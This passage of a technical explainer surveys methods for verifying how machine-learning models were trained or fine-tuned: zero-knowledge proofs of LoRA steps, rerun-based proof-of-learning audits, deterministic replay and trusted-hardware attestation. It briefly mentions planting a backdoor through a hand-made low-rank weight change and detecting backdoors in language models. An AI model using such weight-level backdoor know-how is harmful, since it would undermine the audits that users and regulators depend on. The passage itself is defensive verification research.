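| Claim | Proof of every step | Closeness to the optimum | ZKBoost | Test score | Directional sharpness |
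|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows from the committed data | Yes | Yes, to within ε | Yes, exactly | No | No |
| The trainer followed the stated algorithm | Yes | No | The result is the same as if it had | No | No |
| Picking a seed gave the trainer no advantage | Only if the randomness is trustworthy | Yes, for most confident predictions | Yes, there is no seed | No | No |
| The model does well on new data | No | No | No | Yes, on the auditor's test | Indirect evidence |
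| The cost does not depend on the length of training | No | Yes | No, it grows with the number of trees | Yes | Yes |

A lender with a tree-based credit model could produce both kinds of proof, using ZKBoost for the training and a separate certificate for the model's effects on different groups. The developer of a large language model can't yet prove the full training run, so a certified test score may be the only one of these five it can offer.

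## How can fine-tuning or personalisation on private data be proved?

Most organisations take an existing large model and train it a little further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than the original training, so proving every step is more realistic.

### The claim and its four parts

Maheri and colleagues write personalisation as

θp = P(θ0; Dp)

Here θ0 is the base model, Dp the client's private data, P the adaptation procedure and θp the personalised model. The provider knows θ0 and P. The client, perhaps a phone owner or a hospital, keeps Dp and θp secret. In a proof of personalisation, the client shows that it holds data and a model that satisfy

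C_D = Com(Dp; ρ),  C_θ = Com(θp; r),  θp = P(θ0; Dp)

The proof has to fix the base model, the procedure, the data and the result. Otherwise, a client might start from an outdated version of the base model or a competitor's product, or edit the weights by hand instead of following the procedure. The commitments to the data and the result serve the same purpose as in any proof of training.

Mathematically, a proof of fine-tuning or personalisation is a proof of training in which the initial weights, θ0, are the base model. In practice, the provider already has a copy of θ0, so when a sumcheck ends with a claim about the base weights at a random point, the provider can compute the correct value itself. In principle, the client therefore doesn't need to commit to the base model. However, the prover may now be a phone instead of a server with a large graphics processor. The proof doesn't show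 how the provider trained θ0.

Maheri and colleagues use the term "proof-of-personalization" for a step they assume has already happened. Their examples of suitable protocols are Kaizen, zkDL and the system of Garg and colleagues, all of which are general proofs of training. The systems closest to the definition are described as verifiable fine-tuning and were designed mainly for language models on servers.

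### What LoRA saves

A common way to fine-tune a language model is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

If B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), then

B · A = [3 4; 6 8]

In this example, the trainer needs four numbers to change four weights, which saves nothing. But a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. If the adaptation has rank eight, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two matrices contain only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer.

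Training updates only B and A, so the trainer has far less to prove about the update and far fewer new weights to commit to after each step. But the gradients for B and A depend on the model's error. The trainer must run the text through all the frozen matrices to compute that error, then propagate it back through them to reach the adapters in the lower layers.

A layer needs three matrix products in each training step, and freezing its weight matrix removes only the one that computes the gradient of those weights. The trainer must still prove the other two, along with all the exponentials and other functions between the layers.

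### VeriLoRA: one step on a large model

*VeriLoRA*, originally called zkLoRA, is a system for proving LoRA steps on language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The trainer proves the matrix products with sumcheck and the other functions with lookup tables. The similarly named ZKLoRA is a different system, which proves that someone used private LoRA weights correctly when running a model.

Softmax shows how the tables stay small. It needs exponentials of numbers from a very wide range, and a single table for all of them would be enormous. The trainer therefore splits each number into pieces and uses the fact that exponentials multiply:

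e^(−3.27) = e^(−3) × e^(−0.27)

*VeriLoRA* splits each input into five pieces, each with its own table of 65,536 rows. It looks up each factor separately and proves that it multiplied the factors correctly.

For OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, proving one training step took 249 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Proving the forward and backward passes took roughly two minutes each, and proving the update to B and A took at most about 0.2 seconds, so nearly all the proving time was spent on the frozen model. Checking the proof took 3.7 seconds.

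At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours to prove and just over an hour to check. This is an extrapolation, because the published measurements cover only single steps. Each step used a batch of one text, so proving one pass through 10,000 texts would take about 29 days.

The trainer needs another 554 seconds to produce the commitments. Most of the weights never change, so the trainer should be able to reuse most of this work. If it had to repeat all the work at every step, the 1,000 steps would take more than nine days.

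The paper describes proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but some of its measurements show a smaller slowdown. For a model with 3 billion weights, an ordinary step took 0.89 seconds and the proof took 122 seconds, 137 times as long. Adding the commitments raises this ratio to about 312.

The experiments are evidence that a trainer can prove a training step on a fairly large model, but a full proof of personalisation needs more. The protocol proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but it doesn't prove that each batch came from a dataset the trainer had committed to, so the trainer could use other texts. It uses plain gradient descent, while many people fine-tune with more elaborate optimisers. It also produces a separate set of proofs for each step instead of one proof for the whole run.

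### Proving which data went into each step

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a protocol that would supply these missing parts. The trainer proves that every batch belongs to the committed dataset and that each LoRA update is correct, then combines the proofs recursively. It must also prove that it correctly updated the running averages kept by the AdamW optimiser. Each step produces a hash computed partly from the previous step's hash, which prevents the trainer from skipping or reordering steps.

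The protocol can also enforce quotas. Every example carries tags for its source, licence and subject, and the trainer keeps committed counts of the examples it has used from each category. One set of rules allowed at most 600 medical examples per pass through the data. The trainer proves that the final count is within the limit without revealing which examples it chose. The proof relies on the tags, so a medical record tagged "general" would not count towards the medical limit.

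Unlike most of the proofs described so far, this one accepts results within a stated tolerance, because it approximates softmax and similar functions. A dishonest trainer could choose whichever value within the tolerance suits them at every step. According to the paper, loose tolerances weaken the guarantee. The paper's quality tests used honest runs, in which the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 2% to 3%.

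The reported time and storage requirements are low. On a server with several graphics processors, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Combining 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four processors. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 181 milliseconds.

Clients with small devices could prove only some of their steps. In a simulation with 200 clients, checking 10% of the steps detected a changed learning rate or forbidden data within two rounds more than 99% of the time.

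These figures are hard to evaluate because the description of the experiments doesn't identify the base model or its size, and describes the proof software only as "a modern SNARK/STARK stack with native recursion". The standard batch is 64 texts of up to 2,048 tokens each, yet the proof took about a seventh of the time that *VeriLoRA* needed for one text on a model with 3 billion weights, which may be because the base model was much smaller.

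There are other reasons for caution. The paper's formula for the size of a step has terms for the adapters and for attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to each other. It has none for the frozen weight matrices, although the trainer must prove that the text passed through them correctly. The results also describe one pass through the main dataset as 10,000 steps, but 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 3,125. The protocol is a useful account of what a full proof should contain, but its reported performance needs to be confirmed on a named model.

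### Proving only how the weights changed

The drift proofs of Shang and colleagues show only that the difference between the base model and the adapted model follows an agreed rule, so they don't need to cover the forward and backward passes. The rule can limit the rank, sparsity or size of the change. Such a proof resembles an outcome certificate for fine-tuning.

The rank rule suits LoRA. The small matrices above changed the weights by [3 4; 6 8]. The company turns this table into a polynomial in two variables:

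3 + 4Y + 6X + 8XY = (1 + 2X)(3 + 4Y)

The polynomial splits into a factor with only X and a factor with only Y because the table has rank 1. The company commits to both models and to the factors, and then the verifier picks a random point, say X = 2 and Y = 5. At that point, the polynomial equals 115, which matches the product of the factors, 5 × 23. If the company had changed the 8 to a 9, the polynomial would equal 125. No such pair of factors gives the new polynomial, so any pair the company committed to would almost certainly fail at a random point. For rank 8, the company uses the sum of eight such products.

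The sparsity rule limits how many weights can change. The company commits to a list of changes with at most the permitted number of nonzero entries. The verifier then picks random multipliers, and the company proves that the actual changes and the listed changes give the same sum when multiplied by them. A change outside the list would almost certainly make the sums differ.

For the size rule, the company multiplies each weight's change by a random sign and adds up the results. If two weights changed by 3 and 4, the length of the overall change is 5, by Pythagoras. Depending on the signs, the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7, and its average square is 25, the square of the length. The company repeats this with different signs and proves that every sum is below a threshold.

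Shang and colleagues tested each rule 500 times against a cheating company. The proofs detected every rank-16 update that the company claimed was rank 8 and every update that changed 500 weights instead of 100. They also reportedly detected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas. With 40 random sums and the stated error setting of 0.005, the threshold is about 4.4 times the permitted size. A change of 1.5 times the permitted size would exceed the threshold in only about one sum in 300, so 40 sums should detect it about 13% of the time. The rank and sparsity rules use exact field arithmetic, as other proofs do, and don't have this problem.

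In a larger test, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and applied a mixture of the three rules to its layers. The 1.7-megabyte proof took 6.2 minutes to generate on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. When they tightened the limit from rank 8 to rank 4, the verifier correctly rejected every adapted attention layer. However, the prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments, so these times are better evidence of how running time grows than of how fast a finished system would be.

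A drift proof can enforce a contract that permits only small or low-rank changes. But a company could satisfy that contract with a rank-8 change calculated by hand to plant a backdoor.

| System | Base model | Adaptation procedure | Private data | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriLoRA* | Committed | Proves each step | No proof that batches come from a committed dataset | Single steps, up to 13 billion weights |
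| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Public, identified by a hash | Proves each step within a tolerance | Proves that batches come from a committed dataset | Base model not named |
| Shang and colleagues | Committed by the provider | Limits the change to the weights | Not covered | GPT-2, 124 million weights |

### Using the commitment for a deletion request

A client that has committed to a personalised model can prove later changes to it. Maheri and colleagues apply this to the deletion request described earlier, in which a company wants every phone to remove the influence of certain training examples.

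The ideal way to remove training examples from a personalised model would be to retrain the base model without them and personalise it again on each phone. Neither the company nor the phones' owners could do this alone, because neither has the other's data. In ZK-APEX, the company instead chooses a set of weights to delete, and each phone adjusts its remaining weights to limit the damage.

The company scores each weight by estimating how much the loss on the unwanted examples would rise if that weight became zero:

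score = −g·w + ½·c·w²

Here w is the weight, g is the gradient of the loss and c is the loss's second derivative, or curvature. In the earlier example, with x = 3 and y = 9, the gradient at w = 2.9 is −0.9 and the curvature is 9. The score is 2.61 + 37.845, or 40.455. This is exactly how much the loss rises when the weight goes from 2.9 to 0. In a neural network, the score only approximates this rise.

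The company publishes a list, called the mask, of the weights with the highest scores. It calculates the scores on the base model because it can't see the personalised models. In the main tests, the mask covered 4% of the weights in certain layers.

Setting these weights to zero would also damage what the phone had learned from its owner. The phone therefore uses Optimal Brain Surgeon, a second-order method from the 1990s for shrinking networks. The method needs a curvature matrix, C, that describes how the loss on the owner's data responds when pairs of weights change together. The phone estimates C from the gradients on perhaps 1,000 of the owner's examples and publishes a commitment to C before any deletion request arrives.

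Suppose the personalised model has two weights, 2 and 1, and the mask tells the phone to delete the first. Suppose also that

C = [2 1; 1 2]

The first weight must change by −2. The phone calculates the change in the second weight that does the least harm, which here is +1. The new weights are 0 and 2, and the increase in the second partly compensates for setting the first to zero.

The phone has to find these changes, but the proof only has to confirm them. Writing δ for the list of changes and θu for the new model, it checks three conditions:

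1. The new weights are the old weights plus the changes: θu = θp + δ.
2. Every weight in the mask is now zero.
3. C · δ is zero at every position outside the mask.

In the example, δ is (−2, 1) and C · δ is (−3, 0). Only the second weight is outside the mask, and its entry is zero as required. If the phone had left that weight at 1, C · δ would be (−4, −2) and the proof would fail. The third condition identifies the least harmful adjustment, just as a zero gradient identifies the bottom of a bowl.

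Apart from rounding, these conditions need only addition and multiplication. The proof contains no training steps, exponentials or random batches. Avoiding random batches also matters for security, because earlier research found that a cheating client can exploit the random choice of batches by retraining on permitted examples whose gradients resemble those of the deleted ones.

### How well the deletion works

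In the main test, Maheri and colleagues used ViT-B/16, an image-recognition network trained on photographs, and personalised it on sketches. They tried to make it forget 33,600 images, 2.6% of its training data. Afterwards it recognised 80.9% of the sketches correctly, compared with 81.0% for the ideal procedure of retraining and personalising again.

A second test with another way of personalising the network shows what each part of the method contributes:

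| Model | Accuracy on the images to forget | Accuracy on the owner's sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Mask only | 54.8% | 77.9% |
| Mask and adjustment | 54.7% | 81.4% |
| Retraining and personalising again | 54.7% | 82.3% |

Accuracy on the forgotten images doesn't fall to zero because a model can recognise many pictures it has never seen. The method aims to match the retrained model and does so almost exactly. The adjustment recovers most of the accuracy the owner loses to the mask.

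Forgetting became noticeably weaker when the company deleted 20% of the training data with a mask of the same size. For a small language model trained to write code, the adjustment recovered only about 70% of the original accuracy.

Proving the deletion for the whole image network took about two hours and used less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory. The proof was about 401 megabytes, which a phone could upload in two to three minutes on an ordinary connection. Checking it took about ten minutes, which is a substantial burden for a company with many users, since checking a million proofs would take 1,000 machines about a week.

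Maheri and colleagues say that this is more than ten million times faster than proving that a client had retrained the model. At that ratio, the retraining proof would take over 2,000 years. They estimated its time by measuring how long it took to prove pieces of the calculation for one example, then multiplying by the number of pieces and examples. A proof system designed for training might be much faster, so the comparison mainly shows that their own general-purpose system is unsuitable for proving retraining.

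The prover also ran on an iPhone 14 Pro Max. With the 4% mask, proving one block of ViT-B/16 took 1.1 or 1.4 hours, depending on the settings, and used between 96 and 360 megabytes of memory. The network has twelve blocks, so proving them all one after another would take the phone about 13 to 17 hours.

The paper gives the size of each phone proof as 35 to 54 kilobytes, but the unit should probably be megabytes. The paper reports 401 megabytes for the whole network, which is close to the 420 megabytes that twelve proofs of 35 megabytes would total. At 35 kilobytes each, they would total less than half a megabyte.

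### What the company still takes on trust

If the proof is valid, the company knows that the masked weights are zero and that the other weights follow from the committed model and the committed matrix C. It doesn't know that C describes the owner's data, because the proof doesn't cover how the phone calculated C.

This gives a dishonest client some freedom. In the example with two weights, suppose the client had committed to

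C = [10 3; 3 1]

The changes −2 and +6 would then satisfy all three conditions, and the second weight would become 7 instead of 2. A client could give that weight any value by choosing C to fit the mask, perhaps one that preserved some of what the model was supposed to forget. Committing to C before the mask arrives makes this much harder, but the company still cannot tell whether the matrix is genuine.

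The proof also does not guarantee that the model has forgotten anything. Maheri and colleagues state that it certifies the procedure, and that only tests can show how well the procedure works. The proof does not make the phone erase its old model either. They suggest that every later prediction or update should refer to the commitment to the new weights, but the company would need further proofs or controls to enforce this.

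Finally, the company has to trust that the client committed to its real personalised model. Without a proof of personalisation, a client could commit to a model it never uses, carry out the deletion on that one and send a valid proof. Proving personalisation on a phone looks unrealistic for now. According to Maheri and colleagues, their deletion proof takes less work than proving a single prediction usually does, yet would still take an iPhone more than half a day. Personalisation consists of many training steps, each of which takes more work to prove than a prediction.

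## What can be established by re-running parts of the training?

A verifier who is allowed to see some of the data and weights can repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the trainer's records. Repeating a step takes about as much computing as the original step, while proving it cryptographically can take hundreds or thousands of times as much. Re-running is therefore practical for language models with billions of weights. However, the verifier sees data and weights that a zero-knowledge proof would hide, and she usually checks only a sample of the steps.

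### Proof-of-learning

The approach began with disputes over stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers keep a record of each run as evidence of ownership, since a thief has the finished weights but not the intermediate ones. The record contains checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, along with the training settings, a list of the examples in every batch and a hash of those examples. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.

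The verifier checks it in four stages:

1. She tests whether the initial weights look random. If the run started from an existing model, she asks for a record of that model's training too.
2. She measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each pass through the data, she picks the segments with the largest moves, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats the training with the recorded batches.
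4. She accepts the record if every result is within a set distance, δ, of the next recorded checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues concentrate on large changes in the weights because honest training is usually gradual, so a forger who takes shortcuts is more likely to leave a jump. The first stage checks that the starting weights look random, which stops a thief from presenting stolen weights as a lucky starting point. In tests on two image networks, the weights failed this check after an average of seven training steps for one and a single step for the other.

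The aim was to make forging a record take at least as much work as training the model. Later research showed that forged records could pass the original checks, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Repeating a training run honestly can still produce different weights, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different processors split them differently.

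Jia and colleagues measured how closely re-running training reproduces an image network trained for 200 passes through its data, or 78,000 steps. When they repeated a single step, the result differed from the original by at most about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run, the difference was 96% of that distance. A software setting that removes some of the randomness in training reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

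The verifier must therefore repeat short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint, so the errors don't build up. She must also accept small differences, which weakens her conclusion. In the earlier example, a record with x = 3 and y = 9 moved the weight from 2 to 2.9. With a tolerance of 0.05, she would accept any weight from 2.85 to 2.95. A dishonest trainer could push the weight slightly in the same direction in every segment without failing a check.

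The trainer might also have used different data. At w = 2, a record with x = 1 and y = 11 has an error of −9 and a gradient of −9, so it also moves the weight to 2.9. Given the tolerance, any record with a gradient between −9.5 and −8.5 would pass. Repeating a segment therefore shows that the recorded data could have produced the next checkpoint, but the trainer may have reached it another way. This matters less in an ownership dispute, where a thief may have no plausible training history to offer. A regulator who suspects that a lender used forbidden data needs to know how the lender actually trained the model.

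### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k segments at random. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one check finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 segments will catch the trainer 95% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks will expose it about 3% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 segments, nearly the whole run.

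The formula slightly understates the chance of detection in short runs, because a verifier who never picks the same segment twice does a little better. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the exact chances of detection for ten checks in a run of 200 steps as 5% with one false step, 23% with five and 41% with ten. The trainer must also hand over hashes of all the records before the verifier picks segments, or it could alter the chosen ones to pass the check.

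The verifier can try to improve her odds by checking suspicious steps more often. ReplayAudit, a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, ranks the steps by unusual changes in the loss and in the weights, then takes most of its sample from the top 15% and the rest from the other steps. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, a provider secretly quadrupled the learning rate in five of 200 steps. The ranked method needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of picking one of those steps, compared with 74 for random sampling. When the provider skipped five updates instead, the ranked method needed 92 checks in two of three runs and 33 in the other. The provider also supplies the numbers behind the ranking, so it can try to make false steps look ordinary.

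Even a low chance of detection may deter cheating. Suppose a contractor could save $20,000 by skipping a tenth of the training. Ten random checks would catch this 65% of the time, so a penalty of more than about $31,000 would make cheating unprofitable on average. If someone would gain $1 million from a single false segment, with a 3% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $33 million. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that being caught even once would destroy a provider's reputation. That would probably restrain a large cloud company more than an anonymous one. Xia and colleagues point out that financial deterrence depends on enforceable penalties.

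### Checking which history is true

Shavit, whose work concerns agreements between states, needed stronger evidence than proof-of-learning was designed to give. He calls this stronger evidence a proof of training transcript. The trainer in this setting did run the training and knows its true history, but may want to report a different one. A government might also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run, so making forgery as expensive as training is no longer enough.

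Shavit left the design of a secure protocol as an open problem but suggested some components. The trainer could draw the initial weights from a known random generator and commit to the data and settings before training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that a forger would not know what to prepare for.

Choi and colleagues, who include Shavit, developed some of these ideas into checks on the training data. They compute the random seed from the dataset itself:

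seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), s )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and s is a number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later changes one character in one example, the seed changes completely, and the recorded checkpoints no longer match the data order that the new seed produces. The trainer can still look for a favourable seed by trying several values of s.

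To test whether the checkpoints match the order, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. They measure this for each example as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

Memorisation of a training passage is measured as the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on that passage, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a memorisation of 0.2. In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, memorisation of each segment of the data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after training on that segment and then faded. The pattern was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights. Checkpoints that the trainer had made up, without training on the claimed data, did not show this pattern.

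The verifier only has to run the model on about 1% of the examples, without repeating any training. According to Choi and colleagues, this adds 1.3% to the computation required for the original run. She can therefore test every segment this way and fully rerun only the suspicious ones.

The memorisation test can reveal that a trainer left out some of the claimed data, but it cannot detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to look for. In one experiment, researchers secretly added 5% computer code to a segment of ordinary text. The test missed the code, but the weights had moved unusually far, and repeating the segment exposed the difference.

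Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a small amount of extra data in a few segments, so the checks can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The checks also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data as it goes, so the trainer can't commit to the data beforehand. *PoTS* (2025) targets backdoors in language models and reports that examining the last layer or layers is enough to detect them.

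### Making the rerun exact

If every honest run gave exactly the same weights, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance. She could compare hashes and detect even the smallest difference.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how an auditor can reproduce training exactly on a different type of processor. The trainer and auditor both compute with more digits than the model needs and round after each intermediate calculation, which removes most of the small differences between their results. Numbers close to a rounding boundary can still end up different. If both sides round to one decimal place, and the trainer's processor gets 0.2499 while the auditor's gets 0.2501, the results round to 0.2 and 0.3. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor uses the log to round down too.

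The trainer must log its rounding direction only for values near a rounding boundary, such as 0.25 when rounding to one decimal place. If it logged that it had rounded 0.2999 up to 0.3, an auditor who got 0.3001 would follow the log and round up to 0.4 instead of down to 0.3.

The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, for an image network with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method makes training GPT-2 take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produces 18 megabytes of rounding data per step. At that rate, the log for 10,000 steps would take up 180 gigabytes.

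If training can be rerun exactly, two parties can settle a dispute without a judge repeating the whole run. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects cheating asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from their checkpoints. If the roots match, the training was correct. Otherwise, the trainer and auditor compare hashes down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 checkpoints. The judge repeats only the training just before that checkpoint.

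This catches even a single false step, but the auditor has to do as much computing as the trainer.

Verde reduces the referee's work further. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, the referee finds the disputed step by comparing a few widely spaced checkpoints, then closer ones within the disputed interval. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of the run. They then hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step, and the referee looks for the first operation where they disagree. Often the referee only has to repeat one matrix product, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

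The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them submit the same false result, there is no dispute and nobody checks anything. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or share a data centre.

Verde makes the results match by using a software library that performs additions in the same order on every processor. The fixed order leaves some of the hardware idle. Training a language model with about 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 processor and 374% longer on an older, smaller one. The client also pays for at least two complete runs.

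In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the library to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights from scratch, at about five times the cost of optimised training. Anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers, which means many volunteers could share the work of checking the run. They need the public data and checkpoints to do this, so the method can't be used for a private model.

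ReplayAudit takes a simpler approach, requiring the auditor to use the same type of processor and the same software as the provider. Under these conditions, Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The settings and records needed for this increased the training time of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

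Another experiment tested a complete audit on a 100-step run with three planted faults. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven she checked and rejected the eighth. The provider had reported no change to the weights in that step, but the rerun showed that they had changed. By then she had repeated 34 steps, because she had to start from saved checkpoints and work forward to each selected step. The audit took 145 seconds and the training 363 seconds, so checking a small sample of a short run can take a large share of the original training time.

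### What the checker sees

To re-run a segment of training, the verifier needs the weights from the start of the segment and the examples in each batch. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, weights and code, and that the trainer trusts her to keep them secret. A bank might trust its supervisor with this access, but not a customer or a rival.

The trainer can limit the damage by publishing only hashes of the data and revealing a batch when the verifier asks for it. Jia and colleagues call this lazy verification and calculate how much of the dataset she can expect to see:

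share revealed = 1 − (1 − p)^E

The paper's image networks trained for 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps in each pass. If the verifier repeats just 12 steps per pass, or about 3%, she will see 99.8% of the dataset by the end, because the order changes in every pass and she keeps meeting new examples. In a run with a single pass, she would see only 3%. Repeating only some of the steps, known as lazy verification, does nothing to protect the weights, and a checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

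Shavit suggests running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that are isolated from the outside world. The verifier receives only hashes of the training transcript. The trainer later loads the real transcript onto the isolated computers, which confirm that it matches the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report whether the checks succeeded. The two sides must agree on the computers, which need to be powerful enough to repeat segments of the original run. Some systems described earlier instead prove the sampled steps in zero knowledge, without repeating them openly.

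AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, uses protected hardware for the reruns. It is designed for customers who send their data to a cloud provider for fine-tuning but aren't allowed to see the provider's weights. The protected part of a processor is usually too small to hold a large language model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks. A block might cover four neighbouring layers for eight training steps. The provider saves and hashes the numbers that enter and leave each block, along with the weights at its start and end. Everything in between can be recomputed from these, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

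After training, the customer picks some blocks of the training at random. A protected processor at the provider re-runs them and reports to the customer only whether they passed. Each block's output must be the next block's input, so the provider can't make up a block without matching the blocks around it.

For models with 8 and 14 billion weights, AFTUNE added 11% to 36% to the training time, and checking a block took between 21 seconds and two minutes. Storage is a heavier burden, since even the most storage-efficient setting for the 8-billion-weight model used 131 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a run with 200,000 examples would need about 13 terabytes.

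AFTUNE doesn't generally require reruns to match exactly, so it compares the results within a tolerance. In the training tests, the errors stayed small but grew with block size. With larger blocks, recording therefore takes fewer resources but the check is less precise. The customer must also trust the protected hardware.

### Marker examples

A customer can test whether a hired service trained on her data without seeing any checkpoints. In a method called vTune, which Jin and colleagues describe briefly, the customer hides marker examples in the training data and later checks whether the model has learned them. A marker could pair a meaningless phrase with an unusual reply. If the finished model gives the planted reply when she sends it the phrase, the service probably trained on her data. If a model that wasn't trained on her data had a 1% chance of giving each planted reply, its chance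 of giving five out of five would be one in 10 billion.

This is essentially a harmless backdoor. It needs no reruns or special hardware, and the provider reveals only the model's answers. According to Jin and colleagues, however, it catches only a provider that skips the fine-tuning and returns the base model. A provider that made one pass through the data instead of three, or mixed in other material, could still return a model that has learned the markers. The method also requires the customer to supply the data. A regulator cannot add markers to a lender's loan files after the lender has trained its model.

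## Can trusted hardware vouch for a training run?

AFTUNE checks a fine-tuning job by re-running blocks of it, and only these checks need a protected processor. Newer hardware has enough protected memory to hold an entire training job, so the processor can sign a statement about the run when it finishes. Nobody then has to repeat the run or prove it in zero knowledge.

### What the hardware protects

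A trusted execution environment is part of a computer that shields a program even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how it works. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system and the machine's administrators never hold, and detects tampering with that memory. It also computes a hash of the software as it loads, called a measurement. The processor can sign this measurement with a key built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The signature can be traced to a certificate from the manufacturer.

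Intel's older technology, SGX, protects single applications. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary training software can run inside it. Recent Nvidia graphics processors also have a confidential mode. The main processor and the graphics processor set up an encrypted connection before training starts, and the graphics processor supplies its own signed report on its firmware and settings.

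A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows which program it belongs to. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a system for training shared models on agricultural data that compares the signed measurement with the hash of an open-source program. Anyone can read the program to see what it does and, if the build process always gives the same result, compile it to confirm the hash.

### An attested run, step by step

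Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe a protocol for attesting the training of language models. Applied to the lender, it would work roughly like this:

1. The regulator reads the training program, approves it and records its hash. She sends the lender a random number, the challenge, so that the lender cannot reuse an old attestation.
2. The lender starts the program in a protected virtual machine, and the processor measures the software as it loads.
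3. The loan files enter in encrypted form, and the program decrypts them inside the protected memory. If the machine belongs to a cloud company, a key service can withhold the decryption key until it has checked that the approved program is running.
4. The program hashes the files and the training settings, trains the model and hashes the result.
5. The processor signs all these hashes together with the measurement and the challenge.
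6. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash she approved.

In simplified form, the lender sends her

Sign( h(program), challenge, h(D), h(settings), h(M) )

where h is a hash function, D the dataset and M the finished model. She never sees the data or the weights.

Large datasets complicate the fourth step. If the files don't fit into protected memory, the program has to fetch records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. The machine's owner could let the program hash the correct file and then replace some records before the program trains on them. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore have the program hash each record when it uses it, and multiply the hashes modulo a large prime. Suppose three records have the hashes 4, 7 and 9 and the prime is 101. The product is 252, which leaves a remainder of 50,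 whatever order the records are read in. If the owner replaces the last record with one whose hash is 10, the remainder is 78. The program also includes each record's position number in its hash, so the owner can't supply record 40 when the program requests record 12.

### The signed hash as a commitment

The hashes of the data and the model are binding, so they can serve as the commitments C_D and C_M in other proofs. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's hash to link attestations. One attestation ties the hash to the training data, and another ties it to a score on a test set. A regulator who finds the same hash in both knows that they concern the same weights. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) also includes the hash of each attestation in the next one. It stores them in a public log that accepts additions but no changes, so a verifier can trace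 a model back through every stage of its production.

A plain hash does not fully hide the data, as the guessed loan record showed. The approved program could fix this by adding a secret salt before hashing. It could also compute one of the polynomial commitments described earlier and have the processor sign that. The lender could then train on protected hardware, which takes little extra time, and later prove particular facts about the model in zero knowledge. Duddu and colleagues say their system could incorporate assurances from zero-knowledge proofs, but they have not built this combination.

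### What attestation costs

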